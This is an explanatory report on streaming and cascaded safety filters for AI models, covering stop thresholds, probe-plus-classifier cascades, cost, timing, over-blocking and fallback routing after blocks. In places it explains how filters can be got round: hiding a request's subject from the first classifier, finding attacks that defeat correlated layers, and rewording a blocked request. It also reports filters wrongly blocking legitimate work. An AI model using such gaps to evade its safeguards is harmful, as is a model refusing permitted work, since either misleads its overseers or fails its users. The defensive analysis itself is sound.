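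Lenin and colleagues compare training sets and ways of merging models, but they don compare the same filter with and without onset labels. Their multilingual version is a partial check, since it has onset labels only for English and treats any unsafe response without one as unsafe from its first token. It still reaches an F1 of 83.1 on a benchmark covering 17 languages. F1 doesn't measure when a filter fires, so this result doesn't show that onset labels are worthless, and a high F1 is poor evidence that a filter stops responses at the right moment.

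### Turning scores into a stop

A list of scores is not yet a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response as soon as one of two conditions holds:

- one token scores at least 0.975, or
- two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

The verdict is then final, whatever the later scores would have been. If neither condition ever holds, the response finishes and counts as safe.

The two invented sequences below show the rule at work on very short responses. In the second, the text turns harmful at token 4.

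| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Response that turns harmful | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.88 (stop) | – | – |

The harmless response has one moderate spike of 0.83, perhaps on a word such as "overdose" in a sentence about preventing one. The spike is below 0.975, and the scores on either side of it, 0.11 and 0.32, are below 0.70, so neither condition holds and the reader gets the whole answer.

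In the other response, the score rises to 0.76 at token 5. That is above 0.70, but the previous score was 0.41, so the response continues. At token 6 the score is 0.88, the second in a row above 0.70, so the filter stops the response. By then the reader has probably seen tokens 4 and 5.

A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the harmful response one token earlier, at token 5, but it would also have stopped the harmless one at token 3. The two-token condition delays the stop by one token and lets the harmless answer through. Qwen3Guard's streaming version applies the same two-in-a-row requirement to every flag, with no exception for a single very high score. Lenin and colleagues added the exception because a harmful answer can be as short as one word, and a rule that needs two tokens can never catch it. The exception can also stop harmless responses. If the spike in the harmless response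 had been 0.98 instead of 0.83, the filter would have stopped it, and the low scores afterwards could not have reversed the decision.

Lenin and colleagues criticize rules based on long runs or averages for the same reason. Such rules do well on benchmarks where harmful responses are long, but miss short ones. This criticism seems to apply to Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which averages its scores, but it probably matters less there. Anthropic built that filter to stop detailed help with weapons, and an answer of two or three words rarely contains much detail. HaloGuard, by contrast, covers many everyday harms, for which a short "yes" can be the harmful part.

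Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds 0.975 and 0.70 by trying combinations in steps of 0.025 and keeping the pair that worked best on their six English benchmarks, not by deriving them from a theory of harm. Choosing thresholds on the test data can inflate the score, so they repeated the search on half of each benchmark and scored the other half. The F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. A separate rule for each benchmark would have added about three points, but they used one rule for all six because, when a filter is in use, there is no way to tell which benchmark a request resembles.

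Anthropic sets the threshold for stopping a response according to how many false alarms it will accept. For the first version's chemistry filters, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while raising the false-alarm rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most half a percentage point, with looser limits on two other sets. Anthropic could therefore make the same filter stop more or fewer responses by changing these limits, without changing the constitution or the training. Neither of Anthropic's papers on these filters gives the threshold values.

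### Does the stop come in time?

A filter can correctly flag a response but stop it only after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues tested for this in 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. They cut each response that the output filter had blocked at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, then had a language model judge the text the user would have seen. It judged that text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. Text counted as harmful if it gave away information comparable to an unrestricted model's answer, so a fragment of a procedure might not have counted.

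The Qwen Team compared its streaming filter with human readers. The readers could not reliably agree on the exact token where a response became unsafe, so the team asked them for the first unsafe sentence instead and discarded responses on which they still disagreed. In about 86% of the remaining 813, the filter's first flag fell in the chosen sentence. Timing was harder on responses that included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and informal. The filter detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases. Both figures exclude the discarded responses, where the right moment to stop was most debatable.

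A buffer like the one in Yu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence filter reduces this leak, and Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe subjects.

### Checking a flag before acting on it

Averaging and two-token rules make a filter wait for more evidence. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead has the filter predict the rest of the response. The first check uses the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard. When it flags a token, a second model, built from the same filter with a small trained addition, summarizes how the response is likely to continue. The second model then reasons about the text so far and the predicted continuation, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The second check runs in parallel with the first, so the response can continue during it.

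Wang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. With GPT-4o as the protected model, adding the second check reduced the share of these prompts wrongly blocked from 28.71% to 7.20%, while the share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose only from 12.03% to 12.51%. With DeepSeek-R1, wrongful blocks fell from 20.87% to 9.37%, and the jailbreak success rate hardly changed.

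The Qwen Team found that predicting continuations can make harmless text look dangerous, so it added a judge that must not guess what comes next. FreoStream avoids that problem because its prediction can only cancel a stop. At worst, a bad prediction releases a response that the first filter rightly flagged, and the small rise in successful jailbreaks with GPT-4o suggests that this is uncommon.

A larger filter achieves part of the same improvement without any prediction. On the GPT-4o prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard's streaming filter wrongly blocked 11.41%, compared with 28.37% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version that FreoStream builds on. But the larger version let through 23.95% of jailbreaks, compared with 17.18% for the smaller one. FreoStream improved on both measures because Wang and colleagues also retrained the base filter, using only the part of the training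 signal from the reasoning data that pointed in the same direction as ordinary safety training. Without this step, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 12.51% to 17.10%, while wrongful blocks barely changed.

All these tests use prompts chosen to confuse a filter, so a rate such as 28.71% is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues say they have not yet tested real dialogue or longer responses. Longer responses may be the harder of the two, since a flag near the beginning leaves much more text to predict.

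## How do several layers reach one decision?

FreoStream runs its second check only on responses that its first filter has flagged. In a cascade like this, a filter that is cheap to run screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Anthropic and OpenAI both use cascades around their commercial models, largely because a good filter is too expensive to run on all traffic.

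### The cost of reading everything

Very few conversations involve weapons or cyberattacks, but a filter has to check all of them. Anthropic reports that its first filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The exchange filter that replaced them was harder to get past but used about 50% more compute than they did, because a model the size of Claude Haiku had to process the responses as well as the requests. If that ratio held in general use, filtering would add about 36% to the compute for every conversation, nearly all of it used to confirm that ordinary requests are harmless.

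In a cascade, a second filter checks whatever the first one flags, which Anthropic compares to passing a case to a manager. The first filter can therefore raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of all conversations, the product would be unusable if it also blocked them, but in a cascade it would only send them to the second filter to check.

Missing a harmful exchange is a much more serious mistake for the first stage than a false alarm, because the second filter reads only what the first one flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in their first cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming.

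The average cost of checking an exchange is roughly

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second filters and e is the share of traffic that the first one escalates. In that first cascade, the first filter cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the second filter on everything. But the first filter now accounts for 77% of the bill, and any large further saving has to come from there.

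The linear probe from the previous section makes c₁ almost zero because it reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues that uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter built on the 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In the production system the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the formula puts relative compute at about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

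The table gives their compute figures for all four designs, with the first version set to 100.

| Design | Reads every exchange | Reads escalated exchanges | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | A request filter and an output-only filter | – | 100 |
| Single exchange filter | A filter built on Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 150 |
| First cascade | A small exchange filter | A filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 |
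| Production system | A linear probe | A filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5, combined with the probe | 3.5 |

The cascade explains only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. Even running alone, the newer second-stage filter used about a third of the compute of the old exchange filter. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this partly to more efficient serving software. The last figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the production system adds about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. All these figures come from the developer.

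### One exchange, two scores

Anthropic published the production design in January 2026 as a system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores the exchange while the model writes. If that score passes a threshold, the second filter reads the text of the whole conversation and scores it. The system then combines the two scores to determine whether the response stops.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. (A shadow deployment normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it.) At the rates they report, 100,000 exchanges would divide as follows:

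- The probe alone clears about 94,500.
- It escalates about 5,500 to the second filter.
- The combined score clears about 5,450 of those and stops about 50.

More than 99% of the probe's flags therefore don't stop the response. If every flag had caused a refusal, the system would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges. The 50 stopped exchanges include both correct and mistaken blocks, and the flag rate alone doesn't show how many of each.

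The formula for the combined score is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(filter)

The scores are combined before conversion into probabilities, so zero means even odds of harm. Suppose a toxicology student's question gets +2 from the probe (a probability of about 0.88) and −3 from the second filter (about 0.05). The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which converts to a probability of about 0.44. Anthropic has not published the final threshold, but if it were zero, the student would get the full answer.

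The table adds three more invented exchanges, with both thresholds assumed to be zero.

| Probe | Second filter | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Not run | – | Continues |
| +2 | −3 | −0.25 | Continues |
| +2 | +1 | +1.55 | Stops |
| +6 | −4 | +1.50 | Stops |

In the last row, the second filter gives the exchange only about a 0.02 probability of harm, but the probe's score is high enough to outweigh it. FreoStream, which needs two "unsafe" verdicts, would have let the response continue. Anthropic's second filter can usually cancel a weak alarm from the probe, but it may not cancel a very strong one. It also can't stop anything the probe hasn't escalated, however obvious the harm is in the text. The probe keeps scoring as the response grows, so it may still escalate an exchange later.

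### Why a probe and a text filter work well together

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic kept using the probe's score after escalation, instead of letting the stronger filter decide alone, because the two filters together stopped more attacks than either did by itself.

Averaging two scores helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose both filters have errors of the same typical size, with variance s², and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error of the average then has variance

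s² · (1 + ρ) / 2

When two filters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores removes only 5% of the error variance. It removes 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and half when the errors are uncorrelated. A second filter that makes nearly the same mistakes as the first therefore takes more computation but adds very little accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues compared several pairs of filters on their red-teaming exchanges. Combining the two text filters from the first cascade worked modestly better than using one. Combining the probe with the larger text filter brought a much bigger improvement, and this pair also beat the pair of text filters, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger filter's scores than the smaller text filter's scores were.

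Low correlation between two filters doesn't guarantee that combining them will help. Random numbers are uncorrelated with any filter, and adding them would only make the result worse. But the probe alone did almost as well as the larger text filter, so it probably adds useful information where the two disagree. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which makes all the results look better than they should. This probably matters little for the best pair, because equal weights did almost as well.

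The difference probably arises because the two filters use different evidence. A text filter interprets the conversation with its own, smaller model. The probe uses what the protected model has already computed about the conversation, which may include a meaning the smaller model missed. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output.

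The same tests suggested that a cascade could use even less compute. On the red-teaming data, a probe and text filter together could beat the text filter alone with a hundredth of its compute. Because the second stage uses nearly all of the compute, this implies escalating about 1% of exchanges to it. The production system escalates 5.5%, so it saves less compute than the tests suggested was possible but gives the second filter more chances to catch an attack.

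### OpenAI's subject detector and safety reasoner

OpenAI's first stage instead checks the topic of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, in which a fast classifier determined whether a conversation was related to biology. Only related content went on to a second check, which used more compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. If the first classifier finds that the content is about cybersecurity, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the response using a written list of threats, and that classification determines whether the user may see it. The main classes are low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions.

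A subject is easier to recognise than harm. The first classifier doesn't have to distinguish a question about how vaccines work from one about making a pathogen more dangerous. It escalates both, so the safety reasoner's workload depends on how much of the traffic falls within the subject. A request that hides its subject may never reach the safety reasoner. Anthropic's probe looks for harm directly and can avoid escalating most biology questions, but it has to make a harder judgement with a much simpler tool.

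OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first stage with multiple detectors, some of which use the model's activations, while others are updated versions of the earlier subject classifiers. A flag from any of them sends the content to the safety reasoner. Two detectors that each missed 5% of relevant conversations would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were unrelated, but the second would add nothing if it missed the same conversations as the first. Acting on any flag also sends every detector's false alarms to the reasoner, which is acceptable here for the same reason as in Anthropic's cascade.

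OpenAI says its first stage only selects content for the safety reasoner, which then decides whether to block. In Anthropic's system, the probe's score is still used in the final decision.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check that can interrupt the response. Classifiers on the model's activations detect signs that it may be about to produce harmful content. If they flag something, the system pauses the text shown to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the response or resumes it. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore delays the response but doesn't block it by itself. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, whereas a text filter can in principle be reused.

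A decision can also depend on earlier ones. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk in cybersecurity, so Astra itself declines most dual-use requests it would normally answer. Astra can therefore refuse a question on one account that it would answer on another.

### How well does OpenAI's monitor perform?

The usual measures for a monitor like this are recall, the share of harmful content it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI gives neither in its description of the GPT-5.4 monitor. For Astra, OpenAI tested the two stages together on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic cases. It says the reasoning monitor had "comparable performance to GPT-5.5", which could refer to the monitor used with that earlier model or to GPT-5.5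 itself acting as the judge.

The same card reports an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which sent biology requests to Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The refusal rate measures the model and its filters together, and it counts answers that SecureBio's graders judged to have no real substance as refusals. It therefore can't be read as the monitor's recall and doesn't show how much the monitor contributed.

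Precision can't be calculated from these results alone, because it depends on how common harmful requests are. About 95% of this system's refusals would be correct if half of all requests were harmful, but fewer than 2% would be if one in 1,000 were. Harmless requests in a biology test are presumably harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so the second figure is probably too low for everyday use. Precision measured on a test set full of difficult cases is therefore a poor guide to how often the blocks that users encounter are correct.

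### What reasoning costs in time

OpenAI compares its safety reasoner to its open-weight filter, gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator can change what gpt-oss-safeguard blocks by editing its written policy, while changing a filter trained on a fixed constitution requires new training data. But a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is slow.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, measured this delay for several open filters of similar size. Llama Guard 3, which gives a verdict directly, took 29 milliseconds per input. GuardReasoner, which writes an explanation first, took 792 milliseconds and produced about 269 tokens of reasoning. Their own filter, REALGUARD, reasons in internal states that it never converts into words, and took 57 milliseconds. If someone later needs an explanation, a separate small model can write one in about a quarter of a second.

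REALGUARD was also slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner, with an average F1 of 84.9 against 84.0. But the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard reached 84.5 in 64 milliseconds without a reasoning step, when Liu and colleagues used the more lenient reading of its labels. On these benchmarks, reasoning doesn't seem to add much accuracy to a well-trained filter. The stronger argument for reasoning is flexibility, but REALGUARD doesn't offer the same kind as gpt-oss-safeguard, because Liu and colleagues trained it to answer three fixed questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the response is harmful.

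A cascade reduces the average delay from slow reasoning filters by sending them only some exchanges. If 5.5% of exchanges went to a filter as slow as GuardReasoner, the average delay across all traffic would rise by only about 44 milliseconds. Users whose exchanges were escalated would still wait most of a second for each check, and a streaming filter might need several checks per response. OpenAI's pause keeps the user from seeing harmful text during that wait. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI instead described asynchronous blocks, which run alongside the response. These avoid the wait but can let the user see some of the text before the check finishes.

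### Mistakes that layers share

The calculations above assume that at least some of the filters' mistakes are independent. Anthropic's probe and text filter use different evidence, but they learned from much the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the data they used for the text filters. They also replaced the original labels with scores from another filter of the same family, built on Claude Sonnet 4. The original labels worked about as well, so using the scores instead probably did little harm. But if the constitution wrongly classes a dangerous procedure as harmless, both layers will learn to let it through, and averaging their scores won't correct the error.

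OpenAI tries to limit this problem by training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, which it says is meant to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Separate training can help when one layer has learned a bad pattern from its data, but not when the policy itself is wrong, because OpenAI intends all the layers to enforce that policy.

Tests on known attacks can also make layers look more independent than they are. Cunningham and colleagues measured correlations on attacks already tried against Anthropic's systems. An attacker who knows there are two filters can look for a method that works on both, and the correlation on those attempts may be much higher. Layers also depend on the same serving software, so a bug like the one in Anthropic's bug-bounty test can undermine all of them at once.

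Shared rules also affect harmless work. If the probe wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, a second filter can let it through because the rules allow the answer. But if the rules restrict a penetration tester's harmless work, a more accurate second filter will only block it more reliably.

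## Do the filters reassess the task, or only the text?

The filters mostly assess only the text. A filter assigns a score to a conversation, but it cannot determine who is asking or how the answer will be used. If a penetration tester writes that a client has hired her, an exchange filter includes that statement in its assessment but cannot verify it. When the filter blocks her, the usual next step is to send the same request to a less capable model, and nobody checks whether the block was right. People consider a user's purpose before the conversation, when a customer applies for wider access, or afterwards, when an investigator reviews an account.

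### From the answer alone to the whole exchange

Anthropic replaced its separate request filter and output-only filter with an exchange filter because attackers could exploit the gap between them. Cunningham and colleagues found that some answers looked harmless unless read alongside the request, and some requests looked harmless until the model began to respond. In red-teaming, the exchange filter had fewer serious failures per attempt than the two filters it replaced.

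The request can also make an answer look safer. Steps for neutralising a toxic compound are reassuring after a question about a laboratory spill, but harder to judge without it. Cunningham and colleagues argue for exchange filters on security grounds and did not set out to show this benefit, though it is plausible.

The exchange filter is the ordinary request filter, used without special training because it turned out to work well on whole exchanges. This leaves open how much of the filter's score depends on the answer.

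For Claude, Anthropic says the exchange also includes text that the user never typed, such as files, search results, stored memory and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. There is good reason to read all this because, as Lenin and colleagues point out, a web page or document may contain an instruction that someone planted for the model to follow. But the filter can also react to a passage that has little to do with what the user wants. If a hospital administrator asks Claude to summarise forty files and one is a detailed toxicology report, that report could trigger the biology filter even though the request is clerical.

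She would then have trouble finding the cause, because the details Anthropic returns with an API block do not identify the passage responsible. On its help pages, Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before trying again, but that presumably does little if the trigger is in a file or in memory.

### Does the filter judge the answer at all?

An output-only filter has to score the answer because the answer is its only input. If harmful requests in the training data usually come with harmful answers, a filter that also receives the request can learn to score the request and mostly ignore the answer.

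Lenin and colleagues used 332 matched pairs to test the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 for this shortcut. Each pair had one prompt and two answers, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The filter handled a pair correctly if it flagged only the harmful answer.

| What the filter flagged | Share of pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful answer (correct) | 13.9% | 46 |
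| Both answers | 45.8% | 152 |
| Neither answer | 40.4% | 134 |
| Only the safe answer | 0% | 0 |

Lenin and colleagues put most weight on the last row. They argue that a filter that read the answers would sometimes flag only the safe one, so a filter that never does must be judging the prompt, which both answers share. The zero isn't conclusive by itself, since an excellent filter would never make that mistake either. But an excellent filter would not flag both answers in 152 pairs. Overall, this one flagged 59.7% of the harmful answers and 45.8% of the safe ones. If its two verdicts in each pair had been unrelated, it would have flagged only the safe answer in about 61 pairs. Instead the verdicts usually matched, as they would if the prompt determined both. The answers must have had some influence, because a filter that ignored them completely would have given both answers in every pair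 the same verdict.

The timing of the flags supports the same explanation. On the harmful answers, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began, so many of those flags cannot have been reactions to the harmful passage. A later, intermediate model showed a similar pattern on public benchmarks, where 37.4% of its false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, when there is hardly any answer to judge, its score was 0.59 for safe responses it went on to flag and 0.24 for those it did not.

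The cause was the training data. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in the first training set had any safe text before the harm. The set also included refusals of harmful requests, so the prompt alone did not determine the label. But a refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words, so a filter could probably do well by judging the prompt and the opening, then keeping its verdict. Training therefore did little to teach it to recognize responses that start safe and then turn harmful.

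According to Lenin and colleagues, adding more harmless training examples would not fix this, even if the examples were close to the boundary. The filter needs to be trained on both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. If each prompt appears equally often with both labels, a filter that ignores the answer can do no better than chance, and it can only improve by using the answer. The corrective training set described earlier includes paired responses for this purpose.

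The correction's effect is harder to judge because Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for the filter they released. They report that an early corrective set raised the score from 13.9% to 88%, but different models had written the two sides of each pair in that set, so the filter may have learned to recognise which model wrote the text. The 332 test pairs also came from the same production process as the corrective data, which favours any filter trained on that data.

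The evidence for the released version is indirect. That version improved most on two benchmarks made up mostly of safe answers, many of them to prompts that sound harmful.

| Benchmark | Measure | First version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest-Response | Safe answers wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 5.4% |
| XSTest-Response | Harmful answers missed | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest | Safe answers wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 4.9% |
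| WildGuardTest | Harmful answers missed | 28.7% | 30.1% |

The released version wrongly flags fewer of these safe answers, as a filter that had stopped relying on the prompt would. However, the corrective data also taught the filter to ignore alarming words used innocently, such as "shoot" in a text about photography, and the benchmarks can't separate the two effects. The filter became no better at finding harmful answers on WildGuardTest. Averaging the two models undid part of the correction, so the released version probably still relies on the prompt more than its designers would like.

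### Labels that follow the answer

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, found that many filters for models that take images as well as text block inputs that look dangerous, even when the model would have refused or replied with a warning. In such cases the filter prevents no harm, and the user gets a blunt refusal instead of an explanation.

The OutGuard filter reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's linear probe does. A separate small classifier reads each layer, and the verdict is a vote among the classifiers that did well in validation. OutGuard's training labels depend only on the answer. Five language models voted on whether each response was harmful, and refusals and cautionary replies counted as safe no matter how bad the request was.

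One of their comparisons shows how much the labels matter. LoD, an existing filter, also reads activations but was designed to detect dangerous inputs. Li and Zhan tested it as published and again after retraining it on their own examples and answer-based labels. The figures below are for LLaVA, an open model that processes images.

| Filter | Harmless outputs wrongly blocked | Harmful outputs missed |
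|---|---|---|
| LoD as published | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| LoD retrained on answer-based labels | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% | 5.5% |

Retraining LoD removed most of its wrongful blocks without changing its basic design. Some of this improvement may come from training on examples similar to the test set, since the retraining changed both the data and the labels. Retraining also made LoD miss many more harmful outputs, which is unsurprising because it had previously blocked nearly everything suspicious. OutGuard did better than the retrained LoD on both wrongful blocks and missed harmful outputs.

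OutGuard did much worse on data from other sources, wrongly blocking 20.8% of harmless outputs with LLaVA and 25.6% with Qwen 3.5. Li and Zhan also tested it on safe prompts that merely sound harmful, generating matching images because the original test has only text. Its over-refusal rate on these was 58.4% with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen. Every rival had a higher rate, but a filter that refuses most of these prompts is still reacting strongly to how the request sounds. Answer-based labels seem to help a great deal on familiar data, but they don't guarantee that the filter will judge the answer on other data.

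Anthropic's exchange filter could have the same weakness, particularly because it began as a request filter. The main tests in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison would not reveal it. They count an attack as stopped even if the filter stopped it because of the prompt, and the everyday conversations they used to set the threshold probably contain few prompts that sound harmful. A matched-pair test on this filter would be more informative than another round of red-teaming.

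Some of Anthropic's filters, though, judge the request by design. Anthropic describes the biology filter as detecting either a request for a safeguarded task or a harmful output, so it can block a virology question before Fable 5 has written anything, even if the answer would have been a harmless overview. Lenin and colleagues would count that block as an error, because their labels never depend on the request alone, but Anthropic would count it as correct if the question was within the restricted scope.

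### What happens after a block

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, tested Fable 5 for several hours on the day of its release. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026), he wrote that its guardrails were triggered often enough that the API had gained new mechanisms to deal with them. The main mechanism is the fallback.

A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the category of the block, or list up to three permitted models to try in order. The API runs the same request on the next model only after a filter block. If the first model is overloaded or over its usage limit, the developer gets an error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the original block stands and the reply names a model to retry. An application with many blocked requests can therefore lose its fallbacks at busy times.

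Nothing in this process reviews the filter's decision. The fallback model reads the request afresh and may answer it, refuse it or trigger its own filter, but none of these outcomes reassesses the original block. When a virologist's question moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5, nobody has judged her work to be legitimate. Anthropic relies instead on Opus 5 being less able to help a malicious user, so it matters less whether she is one. This is a reasonable approach, given that a filter can't determine whether a user is legitimate. However, legitimate users whose problems need the stronger model don't get its help.

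A block in the middle of an answer is more complicated, and Anthropic handles it in two ways:

- If the developer is streaming the response, the text already sent stays. The fallback model receives that text and continues from where it stops. It does not receive the first model's reasoning or its tool calls.
- If the developer is waiting for the complete response, the API drops the partial text, and the fallback model starts again without seeing it.

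The same request can therefore produce a different answer depending on how the developer receives it. A streamed answer may come from two models, with a marker where the second takes over. Anthropic generally advises discarding partial output after a block, but here the partial output becomes the beginning of the answer. Since the filter fired on an exchange that included this text, some of the content that triggered it may remain in the final version.

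Later turns usually go to the fallback model as well. The API stores a hash of the conversation so far, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text, together with the name of the model that answered. It keeps this record for about an hour. During that time, requests in the same conversation that allow a fallback skip the original model, because Anthropic expects the filter to block them again and wants to spare the customer the cost of trying. An invented conversation shows the effect:

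- **10:00.** A developer asks Fable 5.1 for help with a security tool. The cyber filter blocks the request, and Opus 4.8 answers.
- **10:20.** In the same conversation, she asks for a clearer name for a variable. The request goes straight to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 does not run.
- **11:15.** The record has probably expired, so Fable 5.1 gets her next request, which is about formatting. Its filter reads the whole conversation, including the request from 10:00, and may block again.

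The second and third requests have nothing to do with security. At 10:20 the routing depends on a record of the earlier block, and at 11:15 the filter may react to the old text. Anthropic doesn't promise that the routing will always work this way, so the filter could run again sooner.

A user can return to the stronger model by starting a new conversation or editing the message that caused the block. The filter then scores the new wording. The user's purpose has not changed, so if an edited request passes, it passes because of the new wording, whether the request is harmless or harmful.

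Haiku 5.5 has no fallback on the server at all, so developers who use it must build the retry into their own software.

### Who weighs the purpose?

People assess the task mainly through access controls. These controls include limits on which capabilities a user gets and on how the model can interact with outside systems, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

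Anthropic has two programmes for this. One, the Cyber Verification Program, lets people who do defensive security work apply for models with reduced cyber safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the programme covered some Opus and Sonnet models, and the company planned to add the Mythos models soon. According to Anthropic's help page for the Opus models, organisations already using Opus 4.8 through the programme can use Opus 5, but not Opus 5.5.

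The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations safeguards designed for professional research and development. The other safeguards stay in place, so an approved virologist would still face the usual cyber filters. Anthropic developed the program with the US government. In September, it had enrolled only its first participants, and access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of American organisations.

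Verification changes the rules that apply to a customer, but the filters still score text. Anthropic considers the customer's purpose when it approves the application, and the filters don't reassess it with each request. Verification should help the penetration tester from the start of this section if she qualifies and the model she wants is in the programme.

Anthropic also offers stronger abilities through Claude Security, a product with a fixed task. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, and it has run on Mythos 5.1 since September. Because the product mostly determines what it is used for, there is presumably less need to judge a user's purpose from what they write.

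OpenAI has similar schemes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, after OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. It also runs Trusted Access for Cyber for security work. George Liu, a blogger who enrolled in that scheme and then applied to Anthropic's cyber programme, calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, though this is only one customer's impression.

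*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes three layers of ongoing checks on approved users of AI tools in biology, modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their members and take responsibility for vetting them. Software would screen the biological sequences that the tool generates. Only the third layer, longer-term monitoring, would compare a user's activity with the research they had declared and look for mismatches.

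### When investigators look at the whole account

Anthropic already does some monitoring of this kind. In September 2026 it said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May that began with an ordinary filter flag. Someone affiliated with a military research institute had asked for help with a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible. Claude refused at first, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models while hiding where the requests came from.

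The investigators had access to the whole account and far more evidence than the filter, including the researchers' affiliation, location and attempts at concealment. Yet Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant well. It closed accounts because of the combination of sensitive research and concealment. A filter with only one conversation therefore has little chance of establishing the purpose, especially when a task is spread over separate requests that can each look legitimate.

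An investigation can also lead to a milder measure than a ban. According to Leong, Anthropic restricted some suspicious accounts to older models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The reasoning is the same as for a fallback, but the restriction applies to everything the account does.

Automated systems can also consider an account's history. Anthropic says it uses "account trust signals", among other means, to make the Opus filters block fewer legitimate requests, but it does not say what the signals are or how much they count. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, as described in the previous section. Both approaches make a request more or less likely to succeed depending on who sends it, but neither gives the system information about why the user wants that particular answer.

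### Reports from users, and models that judge their own answers

Users can report a block they think is wrong, but reporting it does not appear to release the blocked answer. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, so they may help later users with similar questions.

Anthropic reconsiders which tasks to block when it rewrites a filter's constitution. For the biology update in August, it spent several weeks describing benign uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and then generated new training data and retrained the filter. People thus reassessed a whole class of tasks, which the filter could not do itself during a conversation.

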